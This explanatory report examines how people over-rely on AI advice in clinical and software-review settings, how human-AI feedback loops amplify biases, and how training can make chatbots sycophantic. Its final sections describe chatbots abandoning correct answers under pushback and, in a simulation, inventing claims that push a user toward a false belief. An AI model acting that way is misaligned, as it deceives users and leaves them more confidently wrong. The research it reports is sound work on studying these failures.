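Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, like the nurse who moved on. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both kinds of error to attention, as they had with complacency. Some people follow wrong advice because they never consult the other evidence. Others consult it but discount it or barely process it, so showing them more information does not solve the problem. The review also found the bias in teams, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it.

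Most of the experiments in that review used older decision aids. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested the effect with an AI early-warning tool for hospital patients. In their study, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten historical intensive-care cases from a display of vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. There were four conditions: no help from the AI, the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, and the prediction and annotations together. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and performed well if they gave high ratings to emergencies and low ratings to the rest.

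Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are changes relative to unaided scores, not shares of patients misjudged. Morey and colleagues report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, in cases that people without AI had handled easily. Since people were strong on the cases where the algorithm was weak, the two should in theory have compensated for each other's errors.

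Annotations did little to protect participants from a bad prediction. When participants saw both, some of the highlighted data contradicted the prediction, but they still followed it. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo attributes this to the display, which showed the prediction as a solid red bar that overwhelmed everything else. A fainter bar might have had less influence, so the result is partly about one screen design. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Morey and colleagues conclude that the tool changed how participants thought about a case, and that neither laziness nor a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI explains the results. The sample included only a dozen licensed nurses,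 so the study is mainly evidence about students.

Even experienced clinicians can miss an AI's errors, a randomised trial in Pakistan suggests. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors could see the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

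Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those given flawed advice in half their cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the effect of a single error because they include the second group's cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on cases with sound advice, flawed advice lowered the score by about 28 points in each case where it appeared.

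The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than with none. A lower score also doesn't prove that a doctor accepted the error unchecked, because testing a bad suggestion uses up some of the 75 minutes allowed. The trial used ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, but the researchers planted the errors themselves, so a better model would probably change how often doctors see such advice more than how they respond to it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors, in which accuracy ratings beside the advice raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

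The people who gain most from advice may also struggle to judge it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise with second-year medical students, found the largest gains among the weakest students, but the students could not reliably tell whether the chatbot had helped or misled them.

### Deciding to intervene

A supervisor who suspects an error still has to work out what to do instead, which is the subject of Bainbridge's main argument. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate, including the hardest interventions. When the operator has to step in, something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator has to take unusual actions under pressure. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but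 automation tends to produce the opposite because it removes the daily work that maintained the skill.

Bainbridge's description of lost skill fits the arithmetic of gain and delay. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Without practice, people lose their feel for gain and timing in particular, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may make the process oscillate when taking over. The operator then cannot easily tell whether an oscillation comes from the original fault or from the attempt to correct it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators would not have.

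Even a person with intact skills needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over at once, like the Falcon's captain, must act on what the instruments show at that moment.

People who have been watching a system rather than operating it can be slow or poor at recovering when it fails, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made a series of car navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. The experiment had five levels of automation, from lowest to highest: the person decided alone, the system offered suggestions, the system acted with the person's consent, the system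 acted unless the person objected, and the system decided everything. Then the expert system failed and the participants had to carry on without it.

In Endsley and Kiris's study, participants with poorer situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what it implied) took longer to decide after the automation failed. Participants under full automation had taken in the basic data about as well as the others, but they understood less of what it meant for the task. Similarly, a passenger can see every junction the driver sees and still be unable to repeat the route. How much understanding participants lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. If so, telling people to pay attention would not help much, because the participants had seen the data.

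*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) followed this up with a simulated control task and a finer scale of automation. In normal operation, people did best when the machine carried out the actions. When the machine failed, people who had carried out some of the actions themselves recovered better. A designer who looked only at normal operation would have chosen the arrangement that left people least able to cope with a failure.

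In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch and colleagues used a meta-analysis of 18 experiments to examine whether this trade-off is general. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, though less consistently. Situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. This harm was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

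Onnasch and colleagues summarised the experiments by the statistical significance of their effects, so the meta-analysis supports the direction of the trade-off better than its size. The boundary they identified, between analysing information and recommending an action, also offers only limited protection. A program that shows a bakery owner her till records stays on the safer side, while one that tells her to bake 320 loaves does not. But the percentage in the nursing study also stayed on the safer side, since it gave a risk and left the response to the nurse, and it still misled people badly.

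### Acting in time

Some faults leave no time for a person to act. Bainbridge wrote that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. In slower work, a person may have hours to correct each error, but reading the stream of output that contains the errors also takes time.

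Suppose an AI makes 40 changes to a program every hour and each takes three minutes to check. Each hour's changes would take two hours to check, so one reviewer who does nothing else can check at most half of them. If she finds four in five of the faults in the changes she checks, she misses 60% of all faults. She could hold back the unchecked changes, but the queue would grow by 20 an hour, and after an eight-hour day it would take another eight hours to clear. By then the AI may have built new changes on top of a faulty one. She could instead spend 90 seconds on each change and appear to have reviewed everything. Knowing more about programming would help her only as far as it let her check each change faster.

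*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this squeeze at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

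At one company, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company closed the gap mainly with automated reviewers.

| What a pull request received | Before | After |
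|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems, so the figures do not show how many approvals were given without one. But the steady number of commented reviews suggests that reviewers had little spare capacity for detailed work.

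Despite the thinner review, the usual signs of poor quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, a decline that He and colleagues consider slight. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell a little. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same place within two weeks than to open a new feature there. A defender of the company's policy can fairly cite these results as evidence that quality did not fall. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the old reviews had caught little.

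He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. A steady merge rate is weaker evidence of steady quality once the standard for merging has loosened. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but total output grew faster, so reverts fell as a share of it. Someone also has to notice a defect before the code is reverted, so a company that checks its code less closely could record fewer reverts for that reason alone. These figures would not show slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

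Human review at this company thinned because there was so much more to review, not because reviewers gave AI-written code less scrutiny. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-authored changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the target took effect, AI-authored changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge.

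Studies of other organisations have reached different conclusions about how closely people check AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests produced by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than those written by people, although people merged the agents' pull requests sooner. The paper suggests that the agents' changes may have been narrower in scope, which would make the quick merges less worrying.

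*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers pull requests at 224 organisations. About 80% of those without traces of AI got a formal review from another person, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among the heaviest automators, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these AI tools were in use, so AI did not create their habit of skipping review. Their rate later fell below 30% overall, and to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout.

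### Are missed errors a fair price?

A hospital manager could accept all of this evidence and still want the AI, because people also make mistakes without it. A tool that prevents twenty errors and causes one that nobody catches does more good than harm if the errors are equally serious.

An earlier trial in Pakistan supports this view. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomised 60 doctors, of whom 58 finished, to work with or without a language model. Doctors with the model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it (an adjusted gain of 27.5 points), and both groups spent about the same time on each case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so on those cases the doctors would have done better to defer to it more often.

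Comparing this result with that of the planted-error trial cannot show that flawed advice is better than none. Doctors who received bad advice on half of their cases in the planted-error trial averaged 73.3%, while doctors with no model in the other trial averaged 42.6%. But doctors with unaltered advice also scored differently in the two trials, 71.4% in one and 84.9% in the other, so the cases, the marking or the doctors must have differed.

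A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. If good advice improves a decision by g, bad advice worsens it by h, and a share p of the advice is bad, the average effect is

(1 − p) · g − p · h

and the tool breaks even when p = g/(g + h). In the nursing study, the middle of the range was about 60 for g and 108 for h, which gives a break-even point of 36% bad advice. Most hospitals would not keep a tool that was wrong so often, so by this measure a decent one easily pays for itself. These figures describe the best and the worst predictions, however, and they treat all changes in the score as equally important. If the harm from a bad prediction counts ten times as much, perhaps because it sends an emergency patient to the back of the queue, the break-even point falls to about 5%.

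Averages also don't show how errors cluster. Nurses working without the software will make different mistakes, many of which a colleague may catch, but nurses who all use it may miss the same kind of patient, and the colleague who might have objected sees the same low-risk rating. This could continue for months before anyone connected the cases. Morey and colleagues want tests that report strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately, because frequent small gains can hide a rare catastrophe in an average.

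To settle this question for a particular hospital, researchers would need to give the same cases to clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together, and score the cases where the AI is wrong separately from the rest. They would also need to know how often the AI is wrong on that hospital's own patients, how long its errors go undetected, and how much harm each one does in that time. A trial with planted errors provides only part of this information. Because its designers choose the error rate, it can measure how people respond to bad advice but not how often they will receive it.

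A software company could get closer to an answer with less risk by picking some AI-written changes at random for thorough human review and merging the rest after automated review alone. Engineers who did not know which review each change had received would later inspect both groups for defects and trace each service failure to the change that caused it. If the two groups were equally sound after a year, the company could stop worrying about most of the human reviews it skips.

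## How small biases grow as judgements pass between people and AI

A person who checks an AI's work needs her own standard to check it against, and that standard can shift while she works with the AI. In laboratory experiments, a slight human bias grew when a model learned from it, and the next people who worked with the model picked up part of the larger bias.

### Why a model exaggerates a slight bias

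Suppose people have labelled 1,000 blurred photographs of faces, 530 as sad and 470 as happy, and nothing in a photograph predicts which label it received. A program that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match 50.2% of the labels (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always answered "sad" would match 53%. Training a program to match the labels therefore pushes it towards always answering "sad", which turns a bias of 3 percentage points in the labels into one of 50 points in the output.

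An image classifier that can read faces well relies less on whichever label is more common in its training data. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* by training a classifier on four sets of labels. Each image showed an array of 12 faces, and the classifier judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the arrays were truly sad, so the bias is the number of percentage points by which "sad" answers exceed 50%.

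| Labels used in training | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| True labels with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random labels, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last three sets have the same bias and differ only in accuracy. The classifier reproduced the bias when trained on mostly correct labels, and called every array sad when trained on random ones. Training it on people's judgements gave a result in between because people are inconsistent. Someone may call a borderline array sad in one trial and happy in another. A trained classifier gives the same array the same answer every time, so it can turn a weak tendency into a nearly constant one.

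### How the bias passes back to people

The human labels came from 50 people who each judged 100 arrays, seeing each one for half a second. They answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. The figure fell from 56.7% in the first quarter of the trials to 51.9% in the rest, so the bias was shrinking with practice. The classifier trained on these answers called about 65% of new arrays sad.

Fifty new people then judged 150 arrays by themselves and averaged 49.9% "sad", which is no bias. In the next 300 trials, each person gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. When the classifier disagreed, people switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that array, rose from 50.7% "sad" in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

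For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the classifier. Fifty people studied 100 answers from the original group and then judged ten new arrays. They answered "sad" 54.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from the original group's rate. Another 50 people worked with these human partners' answers and learned no significant bias. Two further groups received false information about who their partner was.

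| Real source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People's decisions to switch their answers immediately depended mostly on what they believed about their partner. The amount of bias they learned over the six blocks depended on both that belief and the partner's answers. The human partners had a bias of only about 5 points, compared with the classifier's 15, so the comparison doesn't rule out that people pick up one another's biases. A fairer test would pair participants with a person as biased as the classifier.

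The drift in first answers goes beyond automation bias, because the participants' own judgement, which they would need to detect the bias, had become biased too. If one of them had audited the classifier after the last block, she would probably have accepted many of its incorrect "sad" labels. She would also have disagreed with it less often than at the start, and could have mistaken this for an improvement in the classifier.

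Glickman and Sharot measured one cycle of the loop, from people to a classifier and then to other people. The bias was 3.1 points in the first group, 15.3 in the classifier and, on average, 6.3 in the people who worked with it. The human bias therefore grew by a factor of about 2, or 3.7 counting only the last block. They never retrained the classifier on the newly biased judgements, so any further growth is an inference. If the factor of 2 held, the human bias would go from 3 points to 6 and then 13. It might not hold, because the second classifier would have to label about 81% of arrays sad, and users might stop trusting such a visibly biased classifier.

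A second experiment used a task in which people initially had no bias. The 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving from left to right. They then worked with three algorithms, one at a time and in varying order. One was always correct, one overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points, and one made errors about as large but in both directions. Participants gave their estimate and decided how much weight the algorithm should get before they saw its answer, so they could not copy it.

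Participants learned from both the biased and the accurate algorithm. With the biased one, their own estimates were too high by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 before they used any algorithm. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger when new groups of 50 spent five blocks with a single algorithm. Bias rose by 5.0 points in the group using the biased algorithm, a fifth of the algorithm's own bias, and error fell by 3.6 points in the group using the accurate one. Both changes were still growing by about a point per block.

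Participants could not tell how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate one about a point more influential than the biased one on a seven-point scale, although both had shifted their judgements equally by Glickman and Sharot's measures. However, comparing a gain in accuracy with a gain in bias requires choosing a common scale, and participants may have understood "influence" as advice they were glad to take. Even so, people who do not think an algorithm has affected them have little reason to correct for its influence.

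The third experiment tested social judgement with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When prompted for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. In the United States, men of all races hold 44% of these jobs. Participants saw six faces at a time, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty of them then viewed sets of the generated images for 1.5 seconds each, in 100 trials, and repeated the task. The share of their choices that were white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group of 50 who viewed abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Stable Diffusion was not trained on participants' responses, so this experiment, like the one with dots, tests only the AI's effect on people.

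### Whether the bias lasts, and related experiments

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias persists. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, studied what remains of such a bias once the AI is gone. In their first experiment, 175 students classified tissue images for an invented disease by judging whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images and was correct on all but the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. The students then classified 25 images without it.

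Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the images with 40% dark cells while the AI was advising them and 19% afterwards. Images with 60% dark cells were just as close to the boundary, but the AI's advice on them had been right, and the students later misclassified only 3% of them. This suggests that some of the bias stayed with the students, though the experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout. Students who had read that 20% of the advice was wrong misclassified fewer of the 40%-dark images, 13% with the AI and 7% afterwards. The difference between the groups was significant only in the second half of the assisted phase. On evenly mixed images, which have no right answer, the uninformed students followed the AI's earlier pattern 54% of the time, close to chance.

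The uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate quite well, at 22% when it was really 17%. Knowing how often an AI errs is evidently not enough to identify which answers are wrong. In a third experiment, which added a group without AI, a warning about possible errors helped somewhat, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it.

People seem to take up biased advice more readily when it matches a bias they already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers. Participants already favoured traits stereotypical of the stranger's sex. Advice that reinforced the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and advice that contradicted them reversed it. But in the second experiment,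 participants took up 46% of the bias in the reinforcing advice and only 29% of the bias in the contradicting advice. In a feedback loop, this difference would favour the growth of a bias over its correction. Because the advice stayed on the screen while people chose, the experiments measured its immediate influence, not whether anyone's unaided judgement changed.

Both studies support parts of Glickman and Sharot's account, but neither repeats their full experiment, in which people judged faces, a classifier was trained on those judgements, and new participants then interacted with the classifier. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that studies in this field are often too small and that fewer than one in ten of those he has read come with shared data. This applies less to Glickman and Sharot, who published their data and repeated their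 main effects in new samples, using dots and generated images. An independent laboratory could add most by running the face experiment for a second round, with a classifier retrained on the judgements of people whom the first one had biased.

### The loop through retraining

Commercial models go through a slower version of this loop. People publish text and images that AI has influenced, and developers train later models on some of that material. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* warns that errors and biases could compound with each generation. It compares the process to algorithms that predict house prices, influence what buyers pay, and then use those prices as input for the next prediction.

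In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a loop would lock a population into a false belief. In their model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone takes a new, imperfect measurement in each round. The people report their beliefs and confidence to the AI, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. Each person then combines the broadcast with her own measurements as if it were independent evidence, although it includes her earlier reports. She therefore counts the same evidence twice, reports her inflated confidence to the AI, and counts that evidence again in later rounds.

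The outcome depends on two weights. The AI multiplies each person's reported confidence by λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A trip from the people to the AI and back therefore multiplies the echoed confidence by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the beliefs settle on a false value with probability 1. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of several settings. When the number was 0.9, the beliefs approached the truth, and when it was 1.1, every run ended on a false value.

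When an AI learns from only one person, N − 1 is 1, so the loop locks in only if at least one of them gives the other's confidence more than its face value. With 100 people and a shared model, weights just above 0.1 are enough. A population can therefore lock in through a shared model even if each user gives its answers little weight. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large user base doesn't guarantee lock-in.

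Above the threshold, echoed confidence grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the bakery owner and a chatbot that learns only from her each get one new measurement every Saturday. If both weights are 0.9, her own sales figures account for about 12% of the confidence behind her estimate after 50 Saturdays. If both are 1.1, they account for 0.4%, and the share is still falling. Unlike in the simple rule for reinforcement, outside evidence influences her estimate less as she becomes more confident.

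The theorem establishes only that the final belief will differ from the truth, not by how much. The belief stops changing near the early measurements. If those are independent and come from a hundred people, their average could be very close to the truth, and the main harm would be unjustified certainty. A bias that everyone shared from the start would do more damage because averaging does not remove it, but the model excludes this case by assuming that measurement errors are independent.

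Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions on contested topics, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. Another copy played an expert authority but drew its views from theirs. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one extreme or the other. The instructions probably contributed, because they described the authority as knowledgeable and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. No new evidence entered the discussion either, so opinions had little chance to diversify again.

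Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with early GPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how widely the concepts were spread across it. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If users and models reinforce each other's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and it should fall faster after a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one.

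Diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards at all three version changes with available data, though one of these results did not hold across other measures of diversity. In an analysis of the heaviest 1% of users that adjusted for differences between users and for time, diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, p was 0.07.

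Several explanations other than a feedback loop fit this pattern. A new version with a different style or different abilities could change what people ask about even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. Some tasks may have moved between the cheaper and the more capable model. The GPT-4 data also have an unexplained gap of four months. The statistical method looks for sudden bends in a trend, which helps separate the effect of a new version from slow changes in the user population, but not from other events around the same dates. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of topics also doesn't show that users came to believe anything false, since they may have worked out what the chatbot was good for.

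A company could test these explanations against each other by randomly assigning users to two models that differ only in whether their training included recent user data. If the loop causes the loss of diversity, the loss should be greater among users of the model trained on recent data.

### What fresh outside data changes

Everyone in Qiu and colleagues' formal model receives fresh data in every round, indefinitely, but beliefs still lock in above the threshold. Extra measurements at a steady rate don't move the threshold, because it depends only on the number of people and the two weights. Giving echoed opinions less weight does move it. Keeping a record of where each opinion came from would too, because people and the AI could then avoid counting their own views twice. Qiu and colleagues leave open how far fact-checking, or abilities that a model acquires without human data, would counteract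 the loop.

For the face classifier, fresh outside data would mean correct labels. When it was trained only on correct labels, its bias was 1 point. A rough calculation suggests how many correct labels a mixture would need to keep the bias from growing. If one lap doubles the bias, replacing a share s of the human labels with correct ones changes the growth factor to 2(1 − s), which is below 1 once s exceeds a half. With the factor of 3.7 from the last block, s would have to exceed about 73%. The real requirement may be lower, because correct labels also make the data less noisy and so reduce the classifier's tendency to exaggerate. Glickman and Sharot did not test such mixtures.

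People also need outside data to adjust how much they rely on an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared two experiments that differed only in whether participants received feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant. With feedback, reliance on the advice diverged between the experimental conditions over the trials. Without it, reliance did not change systematically, although participants were sensitive to the assistant's accuracy in some circumstances. In the face experiment, participants saw the classifier's answer after every array but were not shown the correct one.

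## How an agreeing chatbot can turn a doubt into a conviction

The classifier in the face experiment had the same bias whoever used it, but a chatbot can take its bias from the person it is talking to. It can support one person's suspicion that vaccines are dangerous and another's belief that they are safe. Sycophancy is agreement at the expense of accuracy, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. A chatbot that agrees with the bakery owner that her till records are a good guide to demand is not being sycophantic, because she is right.

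In a common test, a model answers a question and then faces an objection to its answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite one such test from 2025, SycEval, in which Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases. In 14.7% of cases, models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The 58.2% also includes switches from a wrong answer to the right one, which may have been what the user needed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models with four increasingly forceful objections, and the models gave up correct answers 43%, 46% and 68% of the time.

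Some of this yielding may reflect a model's own uncertainty. When *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) counted only questions on which a model had shown complete certainty, one model's rate of yielding on economics questions fell from 19.8% to 13.5%, while another's on medical diagnosis fell only from 52.3% to 48.9%. Any rate of sycophancy therefore depends on the model, the question and how hard the user pushes. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of such conversations.

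### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to requests. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If those people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score such answers higher.

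Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next in an idealised case. Preference training multiplies the probability of each answer by

e^(β · r)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and every endorsement gets twice the weight of every correction. The odds of an endorsement go from 1:4 to 2:4, so the rate rises to 33%. A chatbot that never endorsed the mistake would not start to, because there would be nothing to multiply.

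Shapira and colleagues then looked for such a reward gap in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and compared the average scores. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers also had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others.

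The human judgements themselves favour agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, graded replies in three large collections of such comparisons. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in their values, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 percentage points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. A developer who collects votes from one group under one set of instructions may therefore give a model a bias towards agreement that another group's votes would have removed.

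Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. By the end of instruction tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This fits the formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training multiplies an existing tendency. But the three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. The effect might also be larger at a company that trains heavily on its users' votes.

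Instruction tuning also increased some kinds of sycophancy while reducing another. Agreement with the user's opinions rose in all three models, from about 72% to between 80% and 92%, and flattering personal advice rose even more. Giving in to objections on factual questions became less common. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that the word "sycophancy" may cover behaviours with different causes, in which case fixing one might leave the others unchanged.

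### One round of conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agreeing chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. Its imaginary user follows Bayes' rule, which gives exactly how much each piece of evidence should change a belief. Her only mistake is thinking that the chatbot chooses its facts impartially. In the paper's example, she must decide whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she starts out thinking both equally likely. In the simulated world, they are safe. Each round has four steps.

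1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as the day's news stories. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot makes a claim. With probability π, its degree of sycophancy, it makes the claim that best supports what the user has just said, and invents one if neither fact will do. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
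4. The user updates her belief as if the claim were an impartially chosen fact.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot she has doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot could mention a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, or a story about a child's severe allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either, but a sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction or falsely says the study found a link.

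Stories that suggest danger are 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (3/5) as if they are safe (2/5), so each one multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. Each story that suggests safety divides those odds by 1.5, so opposite stories cancel and only the surplus of one kind over the other affects her belief. If she starts at 50%, a surplus of 11 danger stories raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous to 98.9%. A surplus of 12 raises it past 99%, because her odds are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as reaching 99% confidence in the false belief at any point in 100 rounds.

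Her belief affects the evidence through the first step. If q is her current confidence in the false belief, the chance that the next claim supports it is

π · q + (1 − π) · 0.4

With an impartial chatbot, this is 40% regardless of what she believes, but with one that flatters in 80% of its replies, it depends strongly on what she has heard so far.

| Surplus of claims for the false belief | Her confidence in it | Chance that the next claim supports it |
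|---|---|---|
| −3 | 23% | 26% |
| 0 | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 77% | 70% |
| 6 | 92% | 82% |
| 12 | 99% | 87% |

At the start, the evidence still leans slightly towards the truth. If the first claim happens to point the wrong way, her confidence in the false belief rises to 60%, and from then on the evidence favours that belief on average. Nobody planned this, and the chatbot would have supported the truth about vaccines just as strongly if the first claim had pointed the other way.

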